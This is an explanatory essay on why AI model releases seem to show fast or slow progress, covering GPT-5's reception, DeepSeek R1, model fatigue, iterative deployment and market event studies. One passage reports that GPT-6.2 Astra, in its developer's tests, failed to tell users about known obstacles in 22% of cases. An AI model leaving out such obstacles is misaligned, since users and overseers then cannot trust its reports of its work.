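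In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, summarises a technical explanation he gave in *The New Yorker*. He says GPT-3 and GPT-4 were so much better than their predecessors because of larger pre-training runs. After GPT-4, larger runs brought diminishing returns, so companies turned to post-training. He compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He expected post-training to give better products and higher benchmark scores, but no more large leaps in practical ability.

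*New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* called Altman's case that the model was a significant step towards AGI "remarkably unspectacular". OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, replied that the company's scaling laws still held and that it had barely begun to explore post-training.

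### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Epoch AI tested the claim that GPT-5 was a smaller step than GPT-4 by comparing each model with its predecessor. It looked for widely cited benchmarks from each period on which the earlier model scored poorly, then measured how many points the later model gained. Both models made large gains on the benchmarks of their time.

The comparison uses different tests for each step, because GPT-3 could barely attempt the newer ones and GPT-5 would score close to 100% on many of the older ones. Epoch AI tried to choose the tests fairly but acknowledges that the choice is subjective. Choosing tests that the earlier model struggled with also makes a large gain more likely in both steps. Epoch AI counts a rise from 90% to 95% the same as one from 50% to 55%, though the first is arguably harder.

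For three benchmarks, Epoch AI had no score for the original GPT-4 and used the score of a later version. For one of them, that version was GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, which is more than a year newer. This probably makes the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look smaller than it was.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, puts models on one scale. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, gives the horizons in the table, and the multiples are Epoch AI's. The last column divides the months between releases by the number of doublings, which is log₂ of the multiple.

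| Step | Change in time horizon | Multiple | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 36 | 34 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 | 29 | 6.2 |

The second step was smaller but took five months less, so the horizon doubled slightly faster than before. The rounded times give multiples of 33 and 27 instead, which lead to the same conclusion. These figures are hard to reconcile with a stall, but the difference in pace is too small to show an acceleration. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, where AI has improved especially quickly.

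### What later models showed

Marcus and Newport each made a claim about the pace of progress and another about the method behind it. Later models are strong evidence against their claims about pace. In February 2026, METR measured a time horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*. Opus 4.6 was released six months after GPT-5, and its time horizon was more than six times as long, although METR revised how it measures time horizons in between.

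Anthropic's Opus 4.6 more than doubled the record, but OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day, scored 6.5 hours, slightly less than the earlier GPT-5.2. Someone who looked only at OpenAI's release would have seen no progress.

Programmers noticed the change too. Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as small improvements that crossed "an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems became possible. He also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". AI models also got much better at ARC-AGI-2, which Marcus had cited against GPT-5. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on it in the US government's tests the following spring.

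Newport was right that post-training had become a main source of gains, but he underestimated how much it could add. sahilds1 (2026), in *Link*, quotes Willison as explaining that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 on reinforcement learning, and that the results took a little while to become clear. So when critics declared a slowdown, companies were already doing the work that improved coding agents.

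The claims about method have held up better. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, some people had hoped that training models on easily checked problems would also make them much better at tasks that are hard to check, but models improved less on those tasks than they had hoped. It argues that if agents now work well by themselves, this is because companies trained them specifically for that. Newport similarly denies, in his podcast episode *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?*, that there has been a general surge in AI intelligence.

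Marcus also claims support from GPT-6 Astra. In a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called it a genuine advance and felt vindicated because it builds symbolic world models, which are explicit rules for how an environment works. He had long recommended such rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules, and reports that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But OpenAI got this result by developing its existing line of models further, only a year after Marcus had described those models as stuck on the same obstacles.

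### Why GPT-5 looked like a small step

The name GPT-5 led people to expect a jump from GPT-4, but they compared the new model with the best ones they already had. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scores 126, o3 about 147 and GPT-5 150. About 21 of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had therefore been public since OpenAI released o3 in April. A user who had already moved from GPT-4 to o3 would see an improvement of only about three points.

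Different names would have changed the comparison, even with the same models. Understanding AI suggests that OpenAI should have given the GPT-5 name to o1, a much clearer improvement first released in September 2024. Marcus had expected OpenAI to save the name for something remarkable, and he listed this as the prediction he got most wrong.

A major version number with a small capability gain doesn't always lead to disappointment, though. GPT-6 Astra came after six point releases and scored only about four ECI points above GPT-5.6 Sol. That is close to GPT-5's gain over o3, but Astra got a much warmer reception than GPT-5 did. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, reported that Astra's launch post was the most liked in OpenAI's history and joked that the model's one big problem was being "too good".

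Several differences between the launches could explain this. Astra had striking results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-5's biggest strength was coding, which Axios thought unlikely to produce viral examples. OpenAI also gave Astra to selected organisations first, and Alberto wrote his praise before he could use it. GPT-5 reached ordinary users on its first day, when the router was broken. Bad execution and inflated promises probably explain a good part of the GPT-5 backlash, so the backlash is weaker evidence about the effect of frequent releases.

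#### Whether o1 and o3 used up the surprise

People who followed AI closely had already been impressed by o1 and o3, so GPT-5 surprised them less. But most of the public seems to have missed those models too. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, about three and a half months after o1. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.

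*Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, from *Obsolete*, the newsletter that also defended GPT-5, found that most big news sites didn't mention the announcement. The next day, headlines in *The New York Times*, *Wired*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg suggested that AI progress was slowing. This was an informal check, not a systematic study of coverage. It suggests that when an advance is split into several releases, people who don't use AI for hard technical work may never have a moment when the improvement is obvious, rather than just having it sooner.

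ChatGPT's early users had the opposite experience. The app launched in November 2022 on GPT-3.5, whose underlying technology was already nearly a year old. GPT-4 arrived less than four months later, and METR's time horizon rose about eightfold, from 36 seconds to five minutes. Users got more than a year of progress in one upgrade, which is one reason GPT-4 seemed so astonishing. *Obsolete* doubts that any company will repeat this, because competitors now release models almost as soon as they finish training them.

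#### Benchmarks near their ceiling

*New Scientist* based its judgement partly on HumanEval, a programming test on which GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. The gain fell from 67 points to 26, but GPT-5 could have gained at most 33.

GPT-5 was a larger step than GPT-4 if we count failures instead. GPT-4 failed a third of the problems that GPT-3 had failed, cutting failures by a factor of three. GPT-5 cut them from 33% to 6.6%, a factor of five.

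The same calculation still shows a slowdown on some benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4 cut the error rate from 56% to 14%, a factor of four. The rate had fallen to 7% by OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 lowered it little further. The ceiling explains some of the apparent slowdown, but progress on exam questions may also have slowed while progress on longer tasks continued.

#### The default model

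ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and most of them used whichever GPT-5 model the router chose. Ethan Mollick, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, pointed out that "GPT-5" could mean the best available AI or one of the worst. GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis at its highest reasoning setting, but below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. A user could get both settings in one conversation without knowing it.

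If the default mattered, people who deliberately chose the reasoning version should have liked GPT-5 more. Consistent with this, Understanding AI found that experienced technologists praised the model (Nathan Lambert called it "phenomenal"), while many commentators panned it. But these groups differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The default also can't explain the ARC-AGI-2 result, because that score came from GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting.

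### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 had the opposite effect and led many people to overrate the company and China. Commentators announced that China had caught up with the United States, and the news triggered a sell-off in technology shares that *Obsolete* puts at a trillion dollars.

R1 was a strong model, but it didn't overtake the best American ones. It came out 130 days after the preview of o1, the model it most resembled. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, open models needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, which would put the match in late May. OpenAI had also announced the stronger o3 a month before R1, though outsiders could not yet use it.

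R1 benefited from the same mechanisms that had worked against GPT-5. DeepSeek offered the model free in its app and let people read its reasoning, at a time when OpenAI kept its reasoning models for paying subscribers. R1 was therefore the first reasoning model many users had tried, and they compared it with the free version of ChatGPT. The improvement they saw came partly from DeepSeek's work and partly from a general advance that OpenAI had made months earlier. Few people outside the field had noticed V3, R1's base model, when it came out in December, so they saw the progress from both models at once.

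A misleading cost comparison added to the effect. DeepSeek had put the cost of V3's final training run at less than $6 million, and many people repeated this as the cost of matching OpenAI. The figure was a fair measure of that one run, but it left out earlier research and experiments and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, so it didn't show what a newcomer would have to spend to build such a model.

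Some of the alarm was reasonable. R1 showed that a Chinese company could reproduce a new American method within months and give the result away. But it was a mistake to treat one release as proof that the gap had closed, or to expect the next one just as soon. *Obsolete* cites an August 2025 *Financial Times* report that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips with encouragement from the authorities, failed, and gone back to chips from the American company Nvidia.

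### Whether disappointing releases mislead officials

People who worry about AI risk feared that the reaction to GPT-5 would make governments complacent. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that AGI was overhyped. Dave Kasten, who campaigns for AI safety, noticed that people in Washington had quickly begun discussing what would follow from GPT-5's "failure". *Obsolete* connects this mood with the decision soon afterwards to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China.

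The connection is weak. The administration had told Nvidia in July, before GPT-5 came out, that it would approve H20 sales. Sacks had also for some time favoured spreading American technology abroad. GPT-5 gave him a convenient argument, but there is little evidence that it changed his mind.

Press coverage could still have misled officials who had no settled view. The *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, as saying that it made sense for people to focus more on AI's uses than on abstract ideas like AGI. It left out his next sentence, in which he warned that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper added it after he complained.

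Any complacency had ended by June 2026, when the same administration used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its release. Officials were responding to the model's cybersecurity capabilities, which are a more useful guide to policy than its version number or the mood on launch day.

#### When a modest reaction is reasonable

Lambert argues in Interconnects that anyone who expected GPT-5 to be close to AGI should have changed their mind when it wasn't. But he rejects the claim that AI progress had stalled. He found GPT-5 in line with existing trends and expected steady progress for the next 6 to 18 months, though he thought the release made it harder to defend predictions that AI abilities would soon start growing exponentially.

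Suppose a person is unsure whether AI progress is about to take off, continue steadily or stall. A new model that falls on the existing trend can be evidence against both a takeoff and a stall.

| Expectation | Probability before | Chance of an on-trend model | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid takeoff | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| Steady progress | 50% | 70% | 78% |
| Stall | 20% | 20% | 9% |

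Applying the updating rule from the Opus forecast to the on-trend model cuts the probabilities of both a takeoff and a stall to less than half their previous values. Many people reacting to GPT-5 saw that a takeoff had become less likely but missed that a stall had too. They mistook evidence against the industry's boldest promises for evidence that progress had stopped.

The table depends on measuring the trend correctly. Someone who compares GPT-5 only with o3, and expects a full generation's gain, will conclude that GPT-5 is far below trend and move towards "stall". The same result fits steady progress once they account for o3 being only four months old.

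### Model fatigue

By September 2026, the press was calling another response to frequent releases "model fatigue". The term appeared in the headline of the Chinese summary of CNBC's report on that month's launch week. Technology chiefs had complained as early as 2024 that they struggled to choose a model because a better one might soon follow.

Buyers who are tired of new releases may still think AI is improving. Staff have to test each new model on their own work, check its safeguards and adjust their software, and the expected gain from one release, about two ECI points, may not justify this work. It can therefore be sensible for a company to ignore most launches and review its choice of model every six months. It then gets about seven points at once, enough to lengthen the time horizon by a factor of about 2.6.

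Fatigue is also hard to distinguish from resistance to high prices. The stall in Claude Fable 5's share of spending that August could reflect its price as easily as fatigue, and Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models the next month. Cutting prices would help if buyers had decided that the extra capability wasn't worth the extra cost, but not much if they were tired of new models.

In China, a November 2026 column in 钛媒体 described "release inflation" (发布膨胀), in which each launch is worth less because there are so many. Its main example is Google, which released Gemini 4 Argon in late September, Carbon in October, and Hydrogen and Neon in November. Users joked that the company wanted to complete the periodic table. According to the column, demonstrations have also become interchangeable, with every company showing slides, spreadsheets, code and video, and users notice each upgrade less.

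The column's account of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests another reason for indifference. OpenAI's results were excellent, but when the developer Theo Browne asked the model to rewrite a large programming tool to run faster, it spent seven days concentrating on making the code smaller and left the tool 56% slower. Four more days with clearer instructions brought no improvement. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra failed to tell users about known obstacles in 22% of cases, up from 11% for its predecessor.

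One developer's experience can't show that the model was worse overall, but a user who has seen higher scores come with new faults has a reason to distrust the next launch announcement. Browne found that the improvement didn't carry over to his work, whereas Alberto thinks the improvements are real but people no longer feel them because they are getting used to demonstrations that would once have amazed them.

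### Small steps or larger ones

OpenAI has long defended frequent releases as a safety measure. Under "iterative deployment", a company steadily releases improved models so that society can get used to each one and respond before the next arrives. If it kept its models secret for years, people would have to deal with all the changes at once.

The early history of ChatGPT somewhat supports this argument. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning the public about existential risk. An open letter called for a six-month pause on frontier research, and the heads of the major AI companies signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The public could respond because it could see what the models did. But GPT-4 was a large and sudden step for most users, so these events are better evidence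 for releasing models than for releasing them in small steps.

The removal of GPT-4o is more direct evidence that people need time to adapt. According to Roytburg, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had learned a lesson from changing such a widely used product overnight. Platformer recommended giving users several months to move from an old model to a new one. A company can release models often and still follow that advice if it keeps the old ones available. In security, early access to Claude Mythos Preview similarly gave Mozilla time to repair Firefox before the public got a comparable model.

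*Obsolete* argues that iterative deployment may be flawed as a safety strategy because the press and the public now dismiss each small improvement. The thin coverage of o3 and the reaction to GPT-5 support this. Small steps can also weaken safety decisions inside a company. For example, before OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, it tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. It concluded that the model might "marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open models, but would not substantially advance the frontier.

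A rule that compares each release only with the models already available can permit almost any total increase. If the rule allows a gain of up to two ECI points per release, seven releases in a year could each pass and together raise the public frontier by 14 points. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities avoids this because it doesn't depend on what competitors have released.

Another proposal is to slow public releases while research continues. This would give developers more time for testing and make each new model a bigger step, which is harder to ignore. The table shows the effect, assuming capability keeps rising by 14 points a year and each five-point gain still doubles the time horizon.

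| Time between releases | Gain at each release | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 49 days | 1.9 points | 1.3 times |
| Six months | 7 points | 2.6 times |
| One year | 14 points | 7 times |

Just before a launch, the company's own models could also be ahead of its public ones by the full gain of that release. With a year between releases, outsiders would spend months forming their views from models that had fallen well behind. They might conclude that progress had stopped, then have to adapt to a sevenfold increase at once. Officials could avoid relying on outdated models if companies had to show them unreleased ones, but schools, employers and most software companies would still have to judge from the public models.

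No one has compared these approaches in a way that separates the size of a release from hype, access and the quality of the launch. Even frequent releases may not give society enough time to adapt. Lambert thinks companies are building useful capabilities faster than anyone turns them into products, and Alberto expects people to take many years to reorganise their work around AI. If they are right, dividing the same progress into smaller releases won't help much, because people would fall behind either way.

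Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause general releases of new frontier models may provide some evidence on whether people notice one large improvement more readily than several small ones. That evidence would come from the reaction to the company's next public model, if the model is the larger step predicted in the table. It may not be, because Anthropic also moved staff from research to safety work.

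## Measuring the reaction in markets, forecasts and surveys

Many commentators wrote about GPT-5, so their reaction was easy to observe, but they are a small and unusual group. To find out whether releases change beliefs more widely, researchers have compared bond yields, share prices and crowd forecasts before and after launches. All three moved, but it is hard to show that the releases caused the changes, and harder to tell which belief changed. Surveys of the general public are too infrequent for the same kind of test.

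### Before, after and what would have happened anyway

Economists call the method an event study. A researcher picks something that reflects beliefs, such as a bond yield, and records how much it changes over a window of days around each release. Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researcher also needs to know how much they usually move over a window of that length:

effect = change around releases − average change around comparison dates.

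Suppose a bond's yield falls from 4.30% to 4.18% around a release, a drop of 0.12 percentage points, and that the average drop over such a window that year was 0.03 points. The estimated effect of the release is the difference, a drop of 0.09 points. To check whether chance could explain this, the researcher repeats the calculation for 5,000 randomly chosen dates. If 150 of them show a drop at least as large, chance alone would produce such a drop 3% of the time.

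A short window around a release includes less unrelated news, but it can miss people who react early or late. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and investors sold shares in the chipmaker Nvidia heavily a week later. Some people know about a model before its launch, as METR did when it received GPT-4.5 seven days early. A long window includes both groups but also more unrelated events. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and the first Claude on 14 March 2023, so a window that began a week earlier would include the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March.

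Only the surprising part of a release should move a market. If investors already expect a slightly better model this month, its arrival gives them no reason to trade. Prices can therefore stay flat around a launch even when investors strongly believe in AI progress.

### When releases crowd together

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February. A window from the release day to five trading days later ends on 3 March for Claude and 6 March for GPT-4.5, so the two windows share three trading days.

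If each release lowered a yield by 0.04 points on its launch day and had no other effect, Claude's window would contain both falls, a total of 0.08 points, and GPT-4.5's would contain only its own. The simple average would be 0.06 points per release, 50% more than the true effect.

A regression can correct for this by treating each day's change as the sum of the effects of every window open that day. On 24 February only Claude's window was open, which helps separate the effect of a launch day from that of the third day after a launch. In this example the regression would recover the correct 0.04. But the correction assumes that every release has the same effect. If Claude had lowered the yield by 0.06 and GPT-4.5 by 0.02, the regression would give about 0.033 instead of the true average of 0.04.

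The problem gets worse as releases become more frequent, because the windows around them overlap more. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) used windows of up to 61 trading days and counted 16 release dates in 2025. With the longest windows, a typical trading day that year fell inside nearly four of them.

Crowding also makes it unclear which release a study is measuring. On 5 August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, a closed model, and OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight one. GPT-5 followed two days later. Andrews and Farboodi list only Opus 4.1 for 5 August, and Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, lists only gpt-oss, so one study counts the day as a closed release and the other counts it as an open one.

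### Bond yields

Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds, as did Björkegren. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) covers shares. The table gives the main results of all three studies.

| Study | Releases | Window in trading days | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi | 30 dates from four American developers, November 2022 to December 2025 | 15 or 30 either side | Yields fell, by more than 0.1 points on some bonds |
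| Björkegren | 23 open and 24 closed, November 2022 to August 2025 | 15 either side | 30-year yields fell 0.18 points around closed releases and rose 0.13 around open ones |
| Borri and colleagues | 29 from five leading developers, April 2024 to March 2026 | Release day to five days after | Shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by 1.7% |

Andrews and Farboodi chose government bonds because bonds have no direct connection to AI. A technology company's shares can rise because investors expect that company to make money, even if they think AI will barely change the economy. Long-term interest rates depend more on how people see the future as a whole. Someone who expects AI to make everybody much richer, or to kill everybody, has less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Uncertainty lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution.

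Yields fell around releases, whereas a growing belief in either extreme outcome should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi first reported the pattern for models released in 2023 and 2024, and it remained when they added releases from 2025. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

The statistical evidence is moderately strong. With the 15-day window, and after correcting for the number of bonds tested, random dates within each year would produce falls this large about 4% of the time. But release dates are not random, because developers react to each other and launches cluster. Andrews and Farboodi also shifted the whole release calendar against the yield data by up to 199 trading days, keeping the gaps between releases the same, which raised the figure to 8%. With the 30-day window, the figures from the two tests are 13% and 15%.

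They then separated good news about AI progress from bad by checking whether forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier or later around each release. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. Larger moves toward an earlier date tended to come with larger falls in yields in the 15-day window, but not in the 30-day window.

Much of the fall in yields happened before the models came out, starting 10 to 15 trading days earlier. Leaks and early access could explain this. So could some other influence on yields that coincided with launches, although Andrews and Farboodi found a similar result after controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

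Björkegren's results make it harder to attribute the fall in yields to AI progress itself. When he combined all 47 releases, the effect on yields was close to zero, because the rise around open models cancelled the fall around closed ones. Open and closed models use similar technology, so if better AI lowered yields, releases of both should have lowered them. One possible explanation for the rise is that open models lead more companies to borrow and invest in their own AI, which would push interest rates up. But the evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall. For 30-year bonds, the rise narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and in several of his checks it was hard to distinguish from the trend.

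The two studies also disagree about the Metaculus forecast. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved the forecast earlier and those that moved it later. He pooled open and closed models for that test, which could hide an effect if the two kinds move yields in opposite directions. For closed models alone, the estimate was in the direction Andrews and Farboodi would expect, but extremely imprecise.

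#### What falling yields could mean

Under a standard economic model, the average release studied by Andrews and Farboodi lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points for all 30 releases combined. Alternatively, the average release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.9 points for all 30. Andrews and Farboodi note that these figures may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

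Yields could also fall while investors expect faster growth. AI could enrich people who own shares and reduce the expected income of those who mainly hold bonds. It could also give wealthy households more money than they want to spend, and they might put some of it into safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether investors have become more pessimistic about growth. Andrews and Farboodi describe that paper's argument as fiscal, meaning that faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. The price of insurance against an American default barely changed around releases, which counts against that explanation.

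Readers who rely on summaries of this research may get the direction of the effect wrong. MIT Sloan reported that bond prices fell around model releases, but yields fell, which means that prices rose.

### Share prices

Borri and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They call a company exposed to AI, whatever its business, if its shares have recently tended to rise in weeks when AI use grew quickly. Among large American firms, the advertising software company AppLovin had the highest exposure and the vaccine maker Moderna the lowest. The chip designer AMD was also near the bottom.

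Highly exposed shares outperformed by 1.7% around major releases, but adjusting for standard influences on share returns reduces this to 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level. For 36 releases from smaller developers, the same adjustment reduces the advantage from 1.0% to about 0.3%. Investors therefore seem to react more to the leading developers, though the difference could be partly due to chance.

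Most of the gains from AI exposure didn't depend on launches. Highly exposed shares beat the least exposed by 0.60% in an average week, and by 0.34% after Borri and colleagues removed the weeks with a major release. As with bonds, some of the movement around releases came before the launch. Borri and colleagues averaged the 29 release windows without correcting for overlaps, such as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, so they have fewer than 29 independent cases.

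Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in Nvidia's shares. A release may still change investors' views on which companies will benefit without changing the value of the market as a whole.

None of the three studies tests whether markets react less when releases come more often. Andrews and Farboodi analysed each period separately and found falls around good-news releases in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while the number of release dates rose from six to 16 a year. This is weak evidence against the idea that markets are reacting less, because each period has very few releases.

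### Forecasts of general AI

These comparisons rely on a Metaculus question from Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* To qualify, a single system must pass as human in conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, show general robotic abilities, and do well on tests of knowledge.

The median date moved earlier around 17 of Andrews and Farboodi's 30 releases and later around the other 13. This doesn't show that releases usually move the date earlier, because 30 coin tosses would give 17 or more heads 29% of the time.

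A forecast can also move to a later date without any bad news. Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI is equally likely to arrive on any day, with a median five years away. If six weeks pass and it hasn't arrived, the median is still five years away, so the forecast date is six weeks later. The 15-day window on either side of a release covers about six weeks, so a forecaster who updates regularly could report a later date after a release even if they learned nothing from it.

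Whether a release looks like good or bad news for AI progress can also depend on how the forecasting question is defined. Another Metaculus question asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. Around the 13 releases that moved the general AI date later, the probability on this question rose three times and fell once, with an average gain of 0.5 percentage points. Around the other 17 releases, it rose seven times and fell once, with an average gain of 1.3 points. The 2040 question has been uninformative since the autumn of 2023, when its probability passed 95% and had little room left to rise.

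Over longer periods, the forecast date for general AI has moved a lot. The median was October 2033 in about October 2025, but by November or early December 2026 the Metaculus median was 15 April 2030, about three and a half years earlier. An undated and probably older Metaculus estimate, made when fewer people had taken part, was almost the same, at 4 April 2030. Forecasters may have come to expect slower progress and then reversed that view.

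We can't attribute the recent shift to releases, because developers launched dozens of models in that time and forecasters also had other news to consider. The question's page lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the factors pointing to an earlier date, and that update relied mainly on METR's investigation of Anthropic, not on a new model. Forecasters also disagreed widely around the median. In the undated estimate, the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038.

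### Public surveys

The best-known repeated surveys of the general public, such as those by the Pew Research Center and Gallup and the ones collected in Stanford's AI Index, mostly measure whether people use AI, trust it or worry about it, and much less how fast they think it is improving. They typically repeat a question only about once a year, so none of their results can be tied to the timing of releases. Even Andrews and Farboodi's short list has 16 release dates in 2025, so a change from one annual survey to the next could come from any of those releases, from news about jobs, or from people's own experience with AI.

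More frequent surveys would need to be large. If two random samples of n people each split about evenly on a question, the margin of error for the change between them is

1.96 × √(0.5/n).

With 1,000 people in each sample, the margin of error on the change between two surveys is 4.4 percentage points. Most releases probably change public opinion by much less than that. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 19,200 people in each sample.

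Pollsters also rarely know a launch date early enough to run a survey just before it. They could ask the same question every week, or, if a survey is already under way when a model comes out, compare people interviewed before the launch with those interviewed after. People who answer a survey early often differ from those who answer late, so the comparison would have to adjust for age, education and use of AI.

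### The age of the models in published research

People also form beliefs about AI from studies that test what it can do, but these studies often describe models that developers have already replaced. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, recorded the age of the newest model tested in each of 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026.

| Type of publication | Number | Median age of the newest model |
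|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprints | 14 | 56 days |
| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
| All | 40 | 281 days |

In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested models already had a public successor. Only three studies repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Fast publication doesn't solve the problem. One journal published an article three days after accepting it, and the newest model in it was still about 287 days old. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old.

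The sample is not representative. Iacono chose the studies for variety and used GPT-5.6 to help find them. No second person checked his classifications. All 40 studies tested an OpenAI model, which may partly reflect how he searched. His figures could also understate the problem, since he used the newest model in each study even when most of the analysis concerned older ones.

Iacono uses "calendar distance" for the number of days since a model's release. "Generational distance" is how many successors have come out since then and how large those steps were. On 1 September 2026, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost the same age, at 208 and 194 days. But Anthropic had already released three newer Opus models and the more capable Fable, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was still Google's latest Pro model. A study of Opus 4.6 would therefore have been a much more outdated guide to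 Anthropic's models than a study of Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been to Google's.

At its recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the frontier gains about 11 points in 281 days, enough for METR's time horizon to double twice. In the 395 days for journal articles, it gains about 15 points, enough for three doublings. These figures measure the overall progress of the best models, and progress on any particular task could be much slower or faster.

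Old results mislead people most when someone restates them in the present tense. Iacono contrasts the dated result that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024, which stays true, with the claim that "large language models achieve 68%", which may be false by the time anyone reads it. GPT-4o scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing software, and GPT-5 scored 75%, though under somewhat different conditions. GPT-4o was 451 days old when GPT-5 came out, not much older than the newest model in a typical journal article. A study published that week could have correctly reported that GPT-4o failed most of these tasks, but a headline saying that AI can't repair software would already have been wrong.

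Someone who sees a new model every few weeks but keeps reading that AI fails at basic tasks could reasonably conclude that the new models are mostly marketing. Frequent releases make this conclusion more likely because more successors to the tested models appear while a study is under review. Iacono did not measure the effect on public opinion, so its size is unknown.

A model's score or rank can be out of date after one release, while a finding about how students come to trust AI, or how a hospital fits AI into its work, may hold for years. Iacono therefore recommends that researchers name the exact version they tested, date their claims, and repeat only the tests whose results a newer model is likely to change.

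The market studies are also out of date. Andrews and Farboodi's July 2026 revision ends with GPT-5.2, which was then 209 days old. Björkegren's list stops at GPT-5, and the last major release in Borri and colleagues' study is GPT-5.4, from March 2026. None of them covers the government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 or the September week in which four American developers launched models within three days.
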